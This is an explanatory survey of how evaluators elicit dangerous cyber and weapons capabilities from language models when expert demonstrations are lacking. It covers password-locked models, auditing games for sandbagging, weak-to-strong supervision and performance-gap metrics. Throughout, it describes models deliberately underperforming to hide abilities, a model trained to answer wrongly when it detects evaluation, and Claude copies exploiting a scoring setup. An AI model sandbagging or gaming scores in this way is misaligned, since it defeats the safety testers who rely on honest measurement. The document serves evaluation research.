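# Eliciting dangerous capabilities when expert demonstrations are unavailable

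## What it means to elicit a capability, and what an expert normally supplies

Elicitation means getting an AI model to perform a task as well as it can, by prompting it, training it further or giving it tools. Developers and government testers depend on it when they test whether a language model could help someone attack a computer network or make a weapon, because a model that scores badly may still have the ability. The surest known method is to train the model on worked examples from an expert. Those examples are often unavailable for dangerous tasks, so both evaluators and attackers have to make do with something else.

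In April 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute described tests of an Anthropic model in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The tests used two "cyber ranges", simulated networks in which a model has to carry out a long attack. Mythos Preview finished the corporate network in 3 of 10 attempts. It never finished "Cooling Tower", a range built around operational technology, the systems that run industrial equipment. The institute declined to conclude that the model was bad at industrial attacks, because the model had got stuck on the range's ordinary office-IT sections. Each run also stopped at 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), and performance on the ranges was still climbing at that limit. The score therefore does not show whether the model lacked the industrial skill, lacked something else it needed first, or ran out of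 budget. A month later, the institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the same model had finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, though this does not settle what the April version could have done.

An older experiment gives cleaner evidence because the testers changed only the conditions, not the models. In Meta's benchmark CyberSecEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo had scored 0.05 out of 1 on exercises about a common kind of software flaw, and Meta's researchers took such scores as a sign that language models were unlikely to disrupt the field. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's Project Zero security team, noticed that the test required the model to answer without any reasoning. They let the model reason at length, run code, inspect the program as it ran and try repeatedly. GPT-4 Turbo then scored 0.71 with one attempt and 1.00 with ten.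 Under the original conditions it reached only 0.20 with twenty attempts, so repetition alone explains little of the gain. For a smaller model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, adding one sentence that stated the goal of the exercise raised the score from 0.26 to as much as 0.72. The exercises were simple and the models are long out of date, but in this case it is clear that the original test posed the task badly.

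### Showing a capability and possessing one

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) informally defines three terms for such cases. A model *exhibits* a capability if it produces high-quality responses across a set of inputs representative of the task. It *possesses* the capability if it exhibits it under some reasonable prompt, meaning one that does not itself effectively provide the capability. A capability is *hidden* from a developer or an auditor if a prompt that brings it out exists but that party does not know which one it is. A capability that is hidden from one team may therefore not be hidden from another.

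Under the definition of possession, one successful prompt is enough to prove that a model has a capability. Proving that the model lacks it is harder, because even after a thousand prompts have failed, the next might work.

Greenblatt and colleagues illustrate what counts as "reasonable" with the translation of single words from French to English. They consider it reasonable for a prompt to tell the model to imitate a professional translator, but not for it to contain a French–English dictionary, because a model that knew no French could look up the answers. *STaD* (2026), a study of how models combine skills, measured a similar effect. It inserted intermediate results into problems and found that scores rose on three benchmarks, including a set of hard mathematics problems of which the models had solved 25% to 46% unaided. Replacing the inserted values with uninformative placeholder text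 cut accuracy from 100% to about 12%. The improvement therefore came from the values, so the assisted score overstates the model's own ability.

Many prompts fall somewhere between asking a model to imitate a professional translator and giving it a dictionary, and it can be unclear whether they elicit a skill or supply it. It helps to ask whether someone without the skill could have written the prompt. Anyone can write "imitate a translator", and anyone who knows what a test is for can state its goal. A prompt that only an expert could have written may contain the expert's knowledge, but it can still be relevant to risk. French dictionaries are easy to buy, so in practice the public has a model plus a dictionary. The distinction starts to matter when the equivalent of the dictionary is secret.

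Possession in this sense covers what a user could get out of a model by prompting alone. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that it leaves out capabilities that fine-tuning, a further round of training on a particular kind of task, could easily bring out. Anyone with access to the model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine its output, could exploit these capabilities too. A third notion includes them by calling a capability *reachable within a budget* if some combination of fine-tuning, prompting and computing time within that budget makes the model show it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), by safety researchers at Google DeepMind, defines elicitation in much the same way, as finding the score that a model would reach with as much enhancement as a motivated bad actor would carry out.

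Nobody knows how much elicitation is enough. Shah and colleagues concede that there is always some further way to improve a model at a task. An evaluator could use more resources than any likely attacker would, but they think this is probably too conservative and a poor use of effort, and they leave the right amount as an open question. Rule-makers also measure elicitation against likely attackers without specifying how much is required. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the EU's Code of Practice requires developers who sign it to use state-of-the-art elicitation that matches the capabilities of potential misusers. One developer's framework makes a similar promise. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave it 75% on this point and recommended more detail on the resources it assumes attackers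 have and the computing power used for fine-tuning.

The size of the budget can change the result greatly, even without training. The AI Security Institute's *More compute, more capability* estimated the length of cyber task, in human expert time, that the leading models complete 80% of the time. The estimate was roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and roughly 14 hours with 50 million. If the score is still rising when the evaluation stops, the institute treats it as a lower bound. On HealthBench, a set of health-care tasks, however, every model levelled off within its usual budget. Capability in this third sense is best thought of as a curve that shows the best achievable score at each budget.

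### Imitation, trial and error, and checkers

Elicitation relies mostly on two kinds of training. The first, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), trains the model to imitate. The trainer pairs each task with a *demonstration*, a worked example of how to do it. The model computes the probability of each token in the demonstration, given the task and the preceding tokens, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the demonstrated tokens more probable. After enough training, the model responds to new tasks much as the demonstrations do. SFT does not check whether a demonstration is right, so a wrong one pushes the model towards a wrong answer.

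Reinforcement learning (RL) is closer to trial and error. The model makes several attempts at a task, a person or program scores them, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. RL doesn't require a worked example, but it does require scores that reflect how good the attempts are. The scores must also differ, because if every attempt fails equally, there is no better attempt to reinforce.

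The score can come from people who rate the answers, or from a *checker*, any automatic procedure that scores an attempt, such as a unit test for code or an answer key in mathematics. Software security offers good checkers because a program either crashes on a given input or does not, which Glazunov and Brand call "perfect verification". But even when the checker correctly detects a crash, the crash can be poor evidence of the skill being tested. In a harder set of their exercises, some programs had an unintended and much easier way to crash. Removing it lowered GPT-4 Turbo's score over twenty attempts from 0.76 to 0.55.

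### What the expert supplies, and why it goes missing

An expert who helps with elicitation supplies a list of tasks worth testing, correct demonstrations of those tasks, and judgements of the model's answers. Any one of these can be missing while the others are available, though people tend to speak of "expert data" as if they came together.

When a tester wants a model to find an unknown flaw in a program, the tester can set the task and a crash will confirm success, but nobody has a solution to demonstrate. Greenblatt and colleagues modelled this situation in their RL experiments, where trainers lacked good demonstrations but could still judge what the model wrote.

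Answers were harder to judge in another of their tasks, which asked a model to explain what was wrong with a piece of code. They had reference explanations to use as demonstrations, but a correct explanation can take many forms, and unit tests can't recognise it. They therefore counted an answer as valid if a separate model scored it as close enough in meaning to the reference, which is a fallible substitute for judgement.

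For severe risks, the task list is often hard to write because what the developer wants to rule out is abstract. Shah and colleagues give the example of a model that provides an amateur with meaningful help with a biological weapon. Someone has to decide what counts as meaningful and which weapons are in scope, and even then, running the real task from start to finish may be unethical or too expensive. A specialist could demonstrate and grade any single piece of laboratory work and still not know which pieces make up the threat. Evaluators therefore fall back on proxy tasks, such as a multiple-choice test.

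Expert demonstrations can be unavailable for several reasons, and the reason affects what might replace them. For weapons, the reasons are hazard and secrecy, since a collection of correct examples would itself be dangerous and those who know the work may be forbidden to describe it. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), which measures what open models can do once their safeguards are removed, could not release a dataset of weapons instructions. It instead tested knowledge with benign questions and multiplied the result by the model's willingness to respond to dangerous ones. The paper acknowledges that this overestimates the danger if models know less about the dangerous subjects than about the benign ones.

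In other cases, the obstacle is money. Mythos Preview attacked a corporate network, a task that would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. The AI Security Institute timed people on only a little over a third of the shorter tasks in its main cyber suite and relied on expert estimates for the rest. It had few human timings for the six longest. Demonstrations would cost more than timings, because the expert must also record the work in a form that a model can imitate.

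Some tasks have no human expert to ask. Shah and colleagues cite AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as having an intuitive grasp of its subject far beyond any human's. People may also be unable to judge a model's work. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) argue that if a model wrote a million lines of extremely complicated code, people could not reliably say whether the code did what they wanted. They note that imitation and learning from human ratings both assume high-quality human supervision.

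The last reason is easier to overlook because the demonstrations exist and are correct. A model may do best with a strategy that no person would use, such as calling a scoring program far more often than a human would have the patience for, or writing out enormous branching chains of reasoning. Training it to copy a competent human could then make it worse. Glazunov and Brand met a mild version of this problem. They had modelled their set-up on the way human researchers work, and hoped that the model would weigh several hypotheses in one attempt. This proved highly inefficient, and they recommend many independent attempts instead. A tester who has paid for excellent human demonstrations may therefore wrongly believe that nothing more is needed to elicit the capability.

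### Evaluators, attackers and the performance gap

An evaluator and an attacker can use the same methods on the same model but need different results. The evaluator wants an upper bound on risk, meaning a justified claim that nobody within the relevant budget could get dangerous performance out of the model. This claim may become part of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to deploy. The attacker needs only one attempt to work. The newer Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts at Cooling Tower. At that rate, if attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. A real attacker would do less well, since the institute's ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The attacker must also be able to recognise the attempt that worked, which is possible from the network's response alone in a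 cyberattack but not with many other targets.

The performance an evaluator observes is a lower bound on what the model can do. To get an upper bound from it, the evaluator has to argue that the elicitation method recovers most of the model's ability. Supporting that argument requires testing the method on a model whose full ability is already known, and having a way to score the test.

The usual score is *performance gap recovered* (PGR), which Burns and colleagues introduced to measure how much of a strong model's ability comes out when a weaker model supervises its training. Adapted to elicitation in general, it is

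PGR = (after − start) / (full − start)

where *start* is performance before elicitation, *after* is performance once the method has done its work, and *full* is the best that the model can do. (Burns and colleagues used the weaker supervisor's performance as the start.) Suppose that a model solves 20% of a set of tasks at the start and 55% after training, and that its full ability is 70%. The method has gained 35 points of a possible 50, and PGR is 35/50 = 0.7. A method that achieves nothing scores 0, and one that recovers everything scores 1.

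The PGR is accurate only if the estimate of full performance is accurate. Burns and colleagues obtained their estimate by training the strong model on correct answers, while Greenblatt and colleagues built models that perform well only when the prompt contains a password, so the experimenters know what is hidden. If full performance in the worked example were actually 90% and the experimenters had missed it, the real PGR would be 35/70, or 0.5. Even a fairly high PGR can lead to the wrong decision. If a developer regards the model as dangerous above 60%, the trained model passes the test at 55%, even though the model's full performance is above the threshold.

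## How much a few expert demonstrations recover

In 2024, Greenblatt and colleagues used their password-locked models to measure how many good demonstrations it takes to recover a hidden ability. Their work started this line of research, and its results are the natural baseline for judging any substitute an evaluator might use for an expert.

### Building a model with a known hidden ability

A password-locked model imitates a strong performer when the prompt contains a password and a weak performer when it doesn't. For most of their tasks, Greenblatt and colleagues first trained a capable model until it did the task well. They then trained a much smaller model to imitate it, which gave them a weak performer that made a proper attempt but usually failed. Finally, they trained a fresh copy of the capable model on answers from both, pairing the strong answers with prompts that had the password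 at the beginning and end, and the weak answers with prompts that lacked it. Four-fifths of the prompts for weak answers contained a wrong password, which presumably taught the model to respond only to the exact password and not to other odd sentences.

The finished model's score without the password is the starting performance in the PGR formula, and its score with the password stands in for full performance. The experimenters then apply an elicitation method without the password and measure how far the score rises on problems kept out of training. If the method fails, they know the method is at fault, because the model has the ability. However, the password score reflects only what a prompt can bring out, so tools or further training might raise the model's performance above it.

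### One demonstration or several hundred

Greenblatt and colleagues tried SFT on four kinds of task, using models of about 7 billion parameters, which are small by today's standards. One of the four, MMLU, is a multiple-choice test of school, university and professional subjects. The other three have long written answers.

| Task | Problems | Model with the hidden ability | Source of demonstrations | Recovery |
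|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 3,837 | Deepseek-7B-Coder | GPT-4 | Close to full; one demonstration often gives most of it |
| Mathematics | 12,500 | Deepseek-7B-Math | GPT-4 | Close to full; one demonstration often gives most of it |
| Explaining faults in code | 3,726 | Deepseek-7B-Coder | Reference explanations | Fast at first, then stops well short of full |
| MMLU | 15,439 | Mistral-7B | Answer key | Close to full, after a few hundred demonstrations |

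On the tasks with long answers, 512 demonstrations were not much better than four. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest this is because a long answer contains more information and is harder to memorise. The answer in a multiple-choice demonstration is a single letter, which a model can memorise without learning to answer other questions.

The shortfall on code explanations is a measured example of correct demonstrations that don't suit the model. The strong performer had been trained further on scores of its own explanations, and it outperformed a model that only copied the reference explanations. When the experimenters used the strong performer's explanations as demonstrations, recovery was very close to full. Demonstrations with frequent errors recovered less, and RL without demonstrations was less reliable.

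The "single demonstration" result also depended on scoring the model's answers to many other problems. The experimenters trained on the one example for 256, 512 or 1,024 passes and kept whichever number gave the best average score on the test problems. An evaluator with one expert example and no checker would have to guess when to stop, and the published results don't show how much a bad guess would lower the model's score.

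### A blind test with larger models

Greenblatt and colleagues knew which models had hidden abilities. An outside tester usually doesn't, and may have to consider *sandbagging*, which means deliberately performing below one's ability. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, a study led from the UK AI Security Institute, tested whether a team could recognise it. A red team prepared five models. Two of them, Cedar and Oak, were password-locked versions of Llama-3.3-70B, and the other three were benign. A blue team then had to say which models were sandbagging and on which tests. For comparison, it had a small model known to be benign.

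In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and examine the models' internal activity, but it could not train the models. It classified one of the five models correctly. It suspected all three benign models and said it was confident that only Cedar was fit to deploy.

In the second phase, the blue team had 80 more hours and could fine-tune the models on up to sixteen demonstrations per test, written by a stronger model. It used only one because it expected a single example to raise a sandbagger's score without raising a benign model's much. Cedar's scores jumped on test after test, and the team correctly changed its verdict. It also cleared one of the benign models. However, it wrongly cleared Oak, which it had caught in the first phase, so its total rose only to two correct verdicts out of five.

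This score understates how well the training worked. Oak underperformed only on capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model breaks into a small practice system and retrieves a hidden string. The blue team ran out of time before it could train Oak on a demonstration of that task. When Taylor and colleagues trained Oak on one after the game, its score rose by about 35 percentage points. So a single correct demonstration of the right task removed the underperformance from both sandbagging models.

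Supplying Oak's password raised its score by only 13 points, while training on the demonstration raised it by 35. By the PGR formula, the demonstration therefore recovered about 2.7 times the hidden ability. A ratio above 1 means that the password score understated what Oak could do after training. Cedar also scored higher after training than with its password. This helps a tester who wants to know the most a model can do, but it means that the gain from training doesn't measure how much ability was hidden.

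Some benign models improved as well. One gained 10 points on a set of hard science questions, and the small comparison model gained 10 points on part of a reasoning test. Nearly every model became almost perfect at noughts and crosses, because the opponent always played the same way and a model could win by repeating the moves in the demonstration. The demonstration supplied the answers, as the dictionary did in the translation example.

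These gains make improvement after training weak evidence that a model was sandbagging. They are much less of a problem for evaluations of dangerous capabilities, where the goal is to find the model's best score, regardless of why it scored differently before. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers train models on the task being tested, which addresses both deliberate and accidental underperformance. They acknowledge that good demonstrations may be impossible to produce for open-ended work such as research, and that a demonstration in another model's style could disrupt the way a model has learned to reason.

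### Demonstrations of a different task

An evaluator who can't obtain expert examples of a dangerous task can often get them for a harmless one. If training on the harmless task also brought out the dangerous ability, the shortage of expert data would matter much less. The two studies seem to disagree about whether this works.

Greenblatt and colleagues found that training on demonstrations of one kind of task usually unlocked a model's performance on others. They trained password-locked models on 512 demonstrations from a single branch of mathematics, a single level of difficulty or a single group of MMLU subjects, and tested them on the rest. They also locked one model on both code and mathematics and trained it on only one of them. In most cases, the model did about as well as it did after training on examples from the whole range, although results on MMLU varied with the subject. Training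 on some subjects unlocked others even when each subject had its own password.

Taylor and colleagues, by contrast, list training on other tasks among the methods that failed, but their detailed results are more mixed. One demonstration of a science question improved the performance of Cedar, which underperformed broadly, by 17% on capture-the-flag and 41% on noughts and crosses. A demonstration from the reasoning test raised Oak's score on that test by 7% but did not improve its score on capture-the-flag. The blue team had taken this lack of improvement as a sign that Oak was benign, and so wrongly cleared it when it was in fact sandbagging.

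The most likely explanation for the contrast with the earlier study is that Oak was not underperforming on the demonstrated task. In the 2024 experiments the model always was, so training worked directly against the lock. Oak had no lock on reasoning questions, so training on a demonstration of one had nothing to undo. The earlier study also used smaller models, hundreds of demonstrations and more similar tasks. These differences could explain the contrast, but they are less likely to, because Cedar had the same base model as Oak and a single demonstration still unlocked it on quite different tasks. This is an inference from one broad sandbagger and one narrow one, which differed in other ways too.

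In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) found similar evidence in activations, the numbers that a model computes as it processes text. A locked model's activations differed between honest answers and answers where it held back, and the researchers could reverse the difference by editing a few layers. An edit derived from school science questions also brought back withheld answers about hazardous subjects. The edit did not transfer between models that held back for different reasons, such as an instruction in the prompt and a lock trained into the weights. A broad lock therefore seems to suppress answers on many subjects through one shared mechanism, while another kind of underperformance may have a different mechanism.

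This pattern is discouraging for dangerous capabilities, because harmless demonstrations help most against a model that underperforms at everything, while a model (or a developer) trying to pass a safety test has reason to hide only the dangerous skills. Taylor and colleagues also tried a more general method, training the models to answer harmful requests instead of refusing them. The models soon stopped refusing, but no hidden ability appeared, and most of their scores fell. Earlier studies reported success with this approach, often using training examples much closer to the test.

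### Whether locks are too easy to undo

The main objection to all of these results is that researchers added the locks with a short round of fine-tuning, so another short round may easily remove them. An ability that a model has never shown, or that it conceals for its own reasons, could be much harder to elicit. Greenblatt and colleagues raise this objection themselves, noting that a locked model can follow one simple rule about a password and was trained to give good answers when it was built, which makes those answers easier to recover. They expect elicitation to need more samples where good answers are less prominent in the model, and consider their results less informative about accidental underperformance than about deliberate sandbagging. This is a serious limitation because a model may underperform simply because an evaluator set up the test badly.

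To answer the objection that only superficial locks come undone, Greenblatt and colleagues built some models that were locked from the start. This was practical only with tiny models of 18 million parameters, which learned to apply a series of simple functions to four digits. These models needed two to four times as many demonstrations as models that had first learned the task and then acquired a lock through fine-tuning, but all of them eventually unlocked, and the number of demonstrations remained small. The experiment answers the objection, but its toy calculation is much simpler than hacking or biology. In a second check, the researchers replaced the password with a change of language and notation, so that a model did mathematics well in English and badly in Spanish, or the reverse. It was just as easy to unlock.

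Taylor and colleagues agree that locked models may be easier to elicit than real sandbaggers, though they think real sandbaggers could be either easier or harder to detect. A model that has to reason about when to underperform may reveal itself in its written reasoning, which their models never did. But it might also behave well on anything that looks like training and keep underperforming elsewhere. No number of demonstrations would solve this problem if the model could reliably tell training from other situations.

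Newer experiments have tested other kinds of hidden ability. In *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) instructed ordinary models to underperform and then fine-tuned them on a handful of correct answers. Four demonstrations raised Mistral-24B from about 24% to an average of 68% on MMLU. However, results could vary widely between runs. With four demonstrations, Qwen3-32B averaged 77% on a school science test over five runs, with a standard deviation of 32 points. With sixteen, the average was 92% and the standard deviation about 1 point. An evaluator who trained the model once on four examples could easily have concluded that it knew little science.

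In the same study, full fine-tuning reached only 28% and 18% accuracy on two password-locked Mistral models, while putting five solved examples in the prompt gave 58% and 51%. The models clearly had the ability, but fine-tuning, the more powerful method, failed to recover it. Niyigaba and colleagues used four to sixteen demonstrations in their other experiments. If they used as few here, the result fits the 2024 finding that multiple-choice tests need hundreds. Their demonstrations also all came from MMLU, which may not have matched the locked questions. Le and colleagues found fine-tuning highly effective on multiple-choice locks in eleven models of up to 32 billion parameters, so the failure probably had more to do with how the Mistral models were fine-tuned than with the kind of lock.

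They also used RL to train a small model, without a password, to give wrong answers whenever the text suggested an evaluation. Its accuracy fell from 85% to 4%, and editing its activations recovered about 99% of the lost accuracy. This makes it less likely that such results depend on an artificial trigger, but the edit requires examples of the model answering honestly, which someone testing a real sandbagger may not have.

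Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) raise a stronger challenge in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They argue that password-locked models are too easy to unlock to be a good test of elicitation, and report that earlier versions of their own sandbagging model revealed withheld answers after fine-tuning on unrelated text. If unrelated text is enough, then success with an expert demonstration is little evidence that the expertise mattered. Their final model looks for security flaws in code, reports those that a weaker overseer could find and withholds the rest. It kept withholding them after fine-tuning on ordinary chat, including a style of chat they had not prepared it for, though they rate its overall resistance to training as only partial. Their seven tests included a solved example in the prompt and fine-tuning on a weaker model's answers, but no fine-tuning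 on correct answers to the withheld problems, so they did not test whether a few expert demonstrations would unlock this model as they unlocked Oak.

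## Fine-tuning on the outputs of a weaker demonstrator

An evaluator without an expert can usually still get demonstrations from a less able source, such as an amateur or an older model. Some of these demonstrations will be wrong, but in many experiments a model trained on such demonstrations with SFT has outperformed its demonstrator. This matters because SFT that could never do so would be little help in estimating the most the model can do. How much the model improves on its demonstrator depends largely on what kind of mistakes the demonstrator makes.

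### How a student can outperform its teacher

Suppose a teacher labels thousands of four-option questions with 60% accuracy, and a student then trains on the labels. If the teacher's errors are random, each of the three wrong options gets only about 13% of the labels, so the correct option is by far the most frequent label for every kind of question. Because the student can't predict the teacher's errors, the best it can do is learn what the correct answers have in common. If it then always picks the most probable option, its accuracy can exceed 60% and in principle reach 100%.

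Now suppose the teacher makes mistakes only on questions that need a calculation, which make up 40% of the set, and makes the same mistake every time. Because the mistake is consistent, the student can learn it as easily as the correct answers. A student that copies the teacher accurately gets the calculation questions wrong and stays at 60%, and training it on more of the teacher's labels doesn't help because it only learns to copy the teacher more closely.

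The teacher's overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide to its usefulness. If a teacher is right only 30% of the time but spreads its errors evenly over three wrong options, each wrong option gets about 23% of the labels, and the correct one still gets the most. Given enough examples, a student could learn more from this teacher than from one that is right 60% of the time but makes systematic errors. An amateur's errors in a specialist field are probably closer to systematic, because amateurs tend to have the same gaps in their knowledge.

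Unlike this imaginary student, a large language model already knows a good deal before the training starts. It may be able to do the calculations already, and may use the labels mainly as a hint about which task to perform. Burns and colleagues based their research on this possibility, in which the teacher only has to bring out what the student already knows.

### Weak-to-strong generalization

Burns and colleagues at OpenAI coined the term "weak-to-strong generalization" while studying how people could supervise models more capable than themselves. They used a small model as a stand-in for the human supervisor. They fine-tuned it on correct answers to half of a dataset, had it label the other half, and fine-tuned a larger model on those labels. All the models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and pretraining the largest took roughly ten million times as much compute as pretraining the smallest.

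| Task | PGR after plain fine-tuning | What improved it |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language benchmarks, as yes-or-no questions | Above 0.2 even with very weak teachers; often above 0.5 for the largest students | A "confidence loss", which raised the median from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8 where the gap in size was widest |
| Chess puzzles (finding the best move) | Near 0 with the smallest teachers; sometimes above 0.4 with a teacher close to the student in size | Passing the labels up through a chain of intermediate models |
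| Predicting which of two chatbot replies people prefer | About 0.1, and almost never above 0.2 | Extra training on the conversations without the ratings, which added 0.1 to 0.2 |

Larger students recovered more of the gap on the language benchmarks but less of it in chess. Some chess students trained by much weaker teachers did worse than the same model without fine-tuning. PGR here measures improvement over the teacher's score, so it can be positive even when training has made the student worse. An evaluator who uses weak demonstrations should therefore also test the model without fine-tuning and keep the higher score.

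The confidence loss works by giving the student's own opinion some weight. In ordinary SFT, the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, measures how far the student's prediction is from the teacher's label. Burns and colleagues added a second term:

loss = (1 − α) × (distance from the teacher's label) + α × (distance from the student's own answer, rounded to yes or no)

The second term rewards the student for being confident, including when it disagrees with the teacher. For the largest students, α rose from 0 to 0.75 over the first fifth of training. From then on, the student's own answers counted three times as much as the teacher's. The method helped little, or did harm, when the teacher and student were close in size.

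Rewarding the student's confidence also has two limits that matter for dangerous capabilities. To keep the student from giving the same answer to everything, the experimenters set the rounding so that half of each batch came out as "yes". This requires knowing how common each answer should be, and they consider it practical only when there are few possible answers. Tasks such as writing a long plan or a program have many. The method also assumes that the student's confident answers are honest. Burns and colleagues expect models not to be deceptive this early in training, but if a model were sandbagging, rewarding its confidence would probably reinforce its deliberately wrong answers.

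### Mistakes that are easy to copy

Burns and colleagues also directly compared the effects of random and systematic errors. They built simple classifiers on top of a language model's internal representation of science questions. The teacher could use only part of this representation and the student could use all of it, so the student could reproduce all of the teacher's mistakes. When trained on the teacher's labels, the student barely improved on the teacher. When trained instead on correct labels, with enough flipped at random to match the teacher's accuracy, the student became substantially more accurate than the labels.

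In a more extreme test, they wrote the teacher's answer into every prompt so that the student could copy it. The average PGR on the language tasks fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 with plain fine-tuning, and from about 0.8 to 0.05 with the confidence loss. The students' knowledge and the teachers' mistakes were unchanged, so almost all of the gain had depended on the mistakes being hard to imitate.

This also makes the length of training important. When the teacher was much weaker than the student, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the data. Stopping at the peak raised PGR on the language tasks by about 0.15, but finding the peak required checking against correct answers. An evaluator with enough correct answers to do this would have less need for a weak teacher.

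Larger students copied fewer of the teacher's errors than smaller ones did, but Burns and colleagues warn that this trend may not hold for future models. Those models will probably be very good at predicting what people say, including their mistakes, so training them on human demonstrations might produce only human-level work. Today's models have had no comparable training in predicting smaller models' errors, so the experiments may overstate how well weak supervision works.

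The benchmarks may also overstate how well weak supervision works, since similar questions probably appeared in the models' pretraining text. To rule this out, the same researchers used AlexNet, an old image classifier, to teach image models that had been trained without any labels. AlexNet was right 56.6% of the time. The stronger of the two students reached 64.2%, compared with 74.9% when it learned from correct labels, for a PGR of 0.42. Weak supervision can therefore elicit an ability even when a model's earlier training included no demonstrations of it.

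When a demonstrator is reliable only on easy problems, an evaluator could train the model on just those problems. Burns and colleagues tried this with chess puzzles. Training on easy puzzles improved the models' average score, but on the hardest puzzles the models did no better than without fine-tuning, and sometimes slightly worse. On the language tasks, large models trained on easy examples often performed well. The chess result is more worrying for safety testing, because the part of a dangerous task that an amateur can't demonstrate may be the part that keeps amateurs from carrying it out.

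### What later research confirmed and revised

Research since 2023 has mostly confirmed that the teacher's systematic errors limit how well the student can perform. *Trust Functions* (2026) reports that earlier theory attributes the remaining gap partly to these errors, which students inherit unless the structure of the data lets them correct the errors. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) proves, for a simplified statistical model, that training on weak labels does not converge on the right answer. The student's initial knowledge and the teacher's labels are both biased, and combining them doesn't generally remove the bias.

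Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, give a mathematical account of the ceiling. In their model, a student that starts close enough to the correct solution feels a pull towards it during training. If *d* is the student's distance from the correct solution, the pull is at least

μ*d*² − φ*d*

where μ is the strength of the pull that correct labels would exert and φ is the largest bias that the teacher's errors can introduce. This expression is positive only while *d* is greater than φ/μ. Training on the weak labels is therefore sure to bring the student closer until it reaches that distance, and beyond it the guarantee runs out. Additional labels from the same teacher do not make φ smaller.

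Yao and colleagues also tested students that started from different points in pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from general text. They used hundreds of snapshots from two families of open models, Pythia and OLMo. Students from early snapshots failed to surpass their teachers, and the ability to do so appeared fairly abruptly later in pre-training. This fits the idea that weak labels bring out knowledge the student already has.

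Other theoretical work has examined how training on a weaker teacher's labels can fail. Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, analysed small image networks and found that, with plentiful data, the student corrects the teacher's errors early in training but can lose accuracy if training continues. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) considers teachers that have learned a misleading shortcut. If the shortcut's frequency differs between the teacher's training data and the data the teacher labels, the student can fail to surpass the teacher even with unlimited labels.

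Several newer methods try to use the weak labels selectively. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) trains a model to predict which questions the student can already answer, and uses smoothed weak labels only for the others. *Trust Functions* proposes learning when to trust the teacher. Burns and colleagues had earlier tried a simpler filter, keeping only the labels about which the teacher was most confident. This helped when the labels were about 60% accurate, but not when they were 70% to 80% accurate.

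The highest recent score comes from Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*. Two researchers spent a week improving four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23 on a chat dataset, with a 4-billion-parameter student and a half-billion-parameter teacher. Copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five more days, for about $18,000, and reached 0.97. So the student's ability was almost fully recoverable from very poor supervision, though the two researchers had not found a way to recover it.

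An evaluator could not easily repeat this on a dangerous task, because scoring the methods requires correct answers. According to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, the Claude copies had access to an evaluation server, so they could keep the methods that scored well. Anthropic also acknowledges that the copies exploited the scoring in ways it had not anticipated, and The Decoder reported that the gains vanished in production. The score of 0.97 is best read as the result of a search on one dataset with the answers available for scoring.

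### Long answers and the Claude 3 evaluation

In the language and chess experiments, students had to produce only a single label or move. Dangerous tasks usually require long answers, and Greenblatt and colleagues provide better evidence about those. They fine-tuned their password-locked models on answers from Llama-7B, an older model that performed better than the locked models did without the password but worse than they did with it. The fine-tuned models outperformed Llama-7B but stayed below their full performance, often far below it, no matter how many Llama-7B answers they were trained on. In code and mathematics, by contrast, one good demonstration had often been enough.

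The researchers suggest that the locked models overtook Llama-7B because imitating it completely, including its errors, was too hard for them. In a variation that supports this, they gave some models a second password, which made them imitate a performer of intermediate skill, and then trained them without any password on that performer's answers. These models settled at the performer's level faster and matched it more closely than the others did. A sandbagging model that had already learned to imitate weaker performers might also settle at the demonstrator's level, and an evaluator could mistake that level for the model's limit.

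Early stopping was also less useful here than on the language benchmarks. The models' accuracy during training rose above its final level only in mathematics with Llama-7B's answers, and then only slightly.

Greenblatt and colleagues used these results to criticise Anthropic's 2024 evaluation of Claude 3 for abilities related to cyberattacks and to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For that evaluation, Anthropic had fine-tuned Claude 3 on demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude. If a model trained on a weaker model's answers performs below its full ability, a low score after such training is weaker evidence that the ability is absent. The criticism was also relevant to OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which, like Anthropic, planned at the time to use fine-tuning in their evaluations.

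The criticism concerns what the test could prove. It is not evidence that Claude 3 had a dangerous ability that Anthropic missed. The criticism is also weaker if the earlier Claude did the tasks well, or if its answers served mainly to get the newer model to attempt them. An evaluator can partly check for the problem by comparing the demonstrator's score with the model's scores before and after fine-tuning. If the fine-tuned model's score is close to the demonstrator's, the demonstrations may be limiting it.

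Weak demonstrations may be more useful as a first step before RL. When Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned models briefly on mediocre answers and then switched to RL, the models often reached high accuracy sooner than with RL alone. The first stage has to be short, and the best time to switch was earlier than one would have guessed from the models' accuracy on test problems. Ryd and colleagues have since studied a similar combination.

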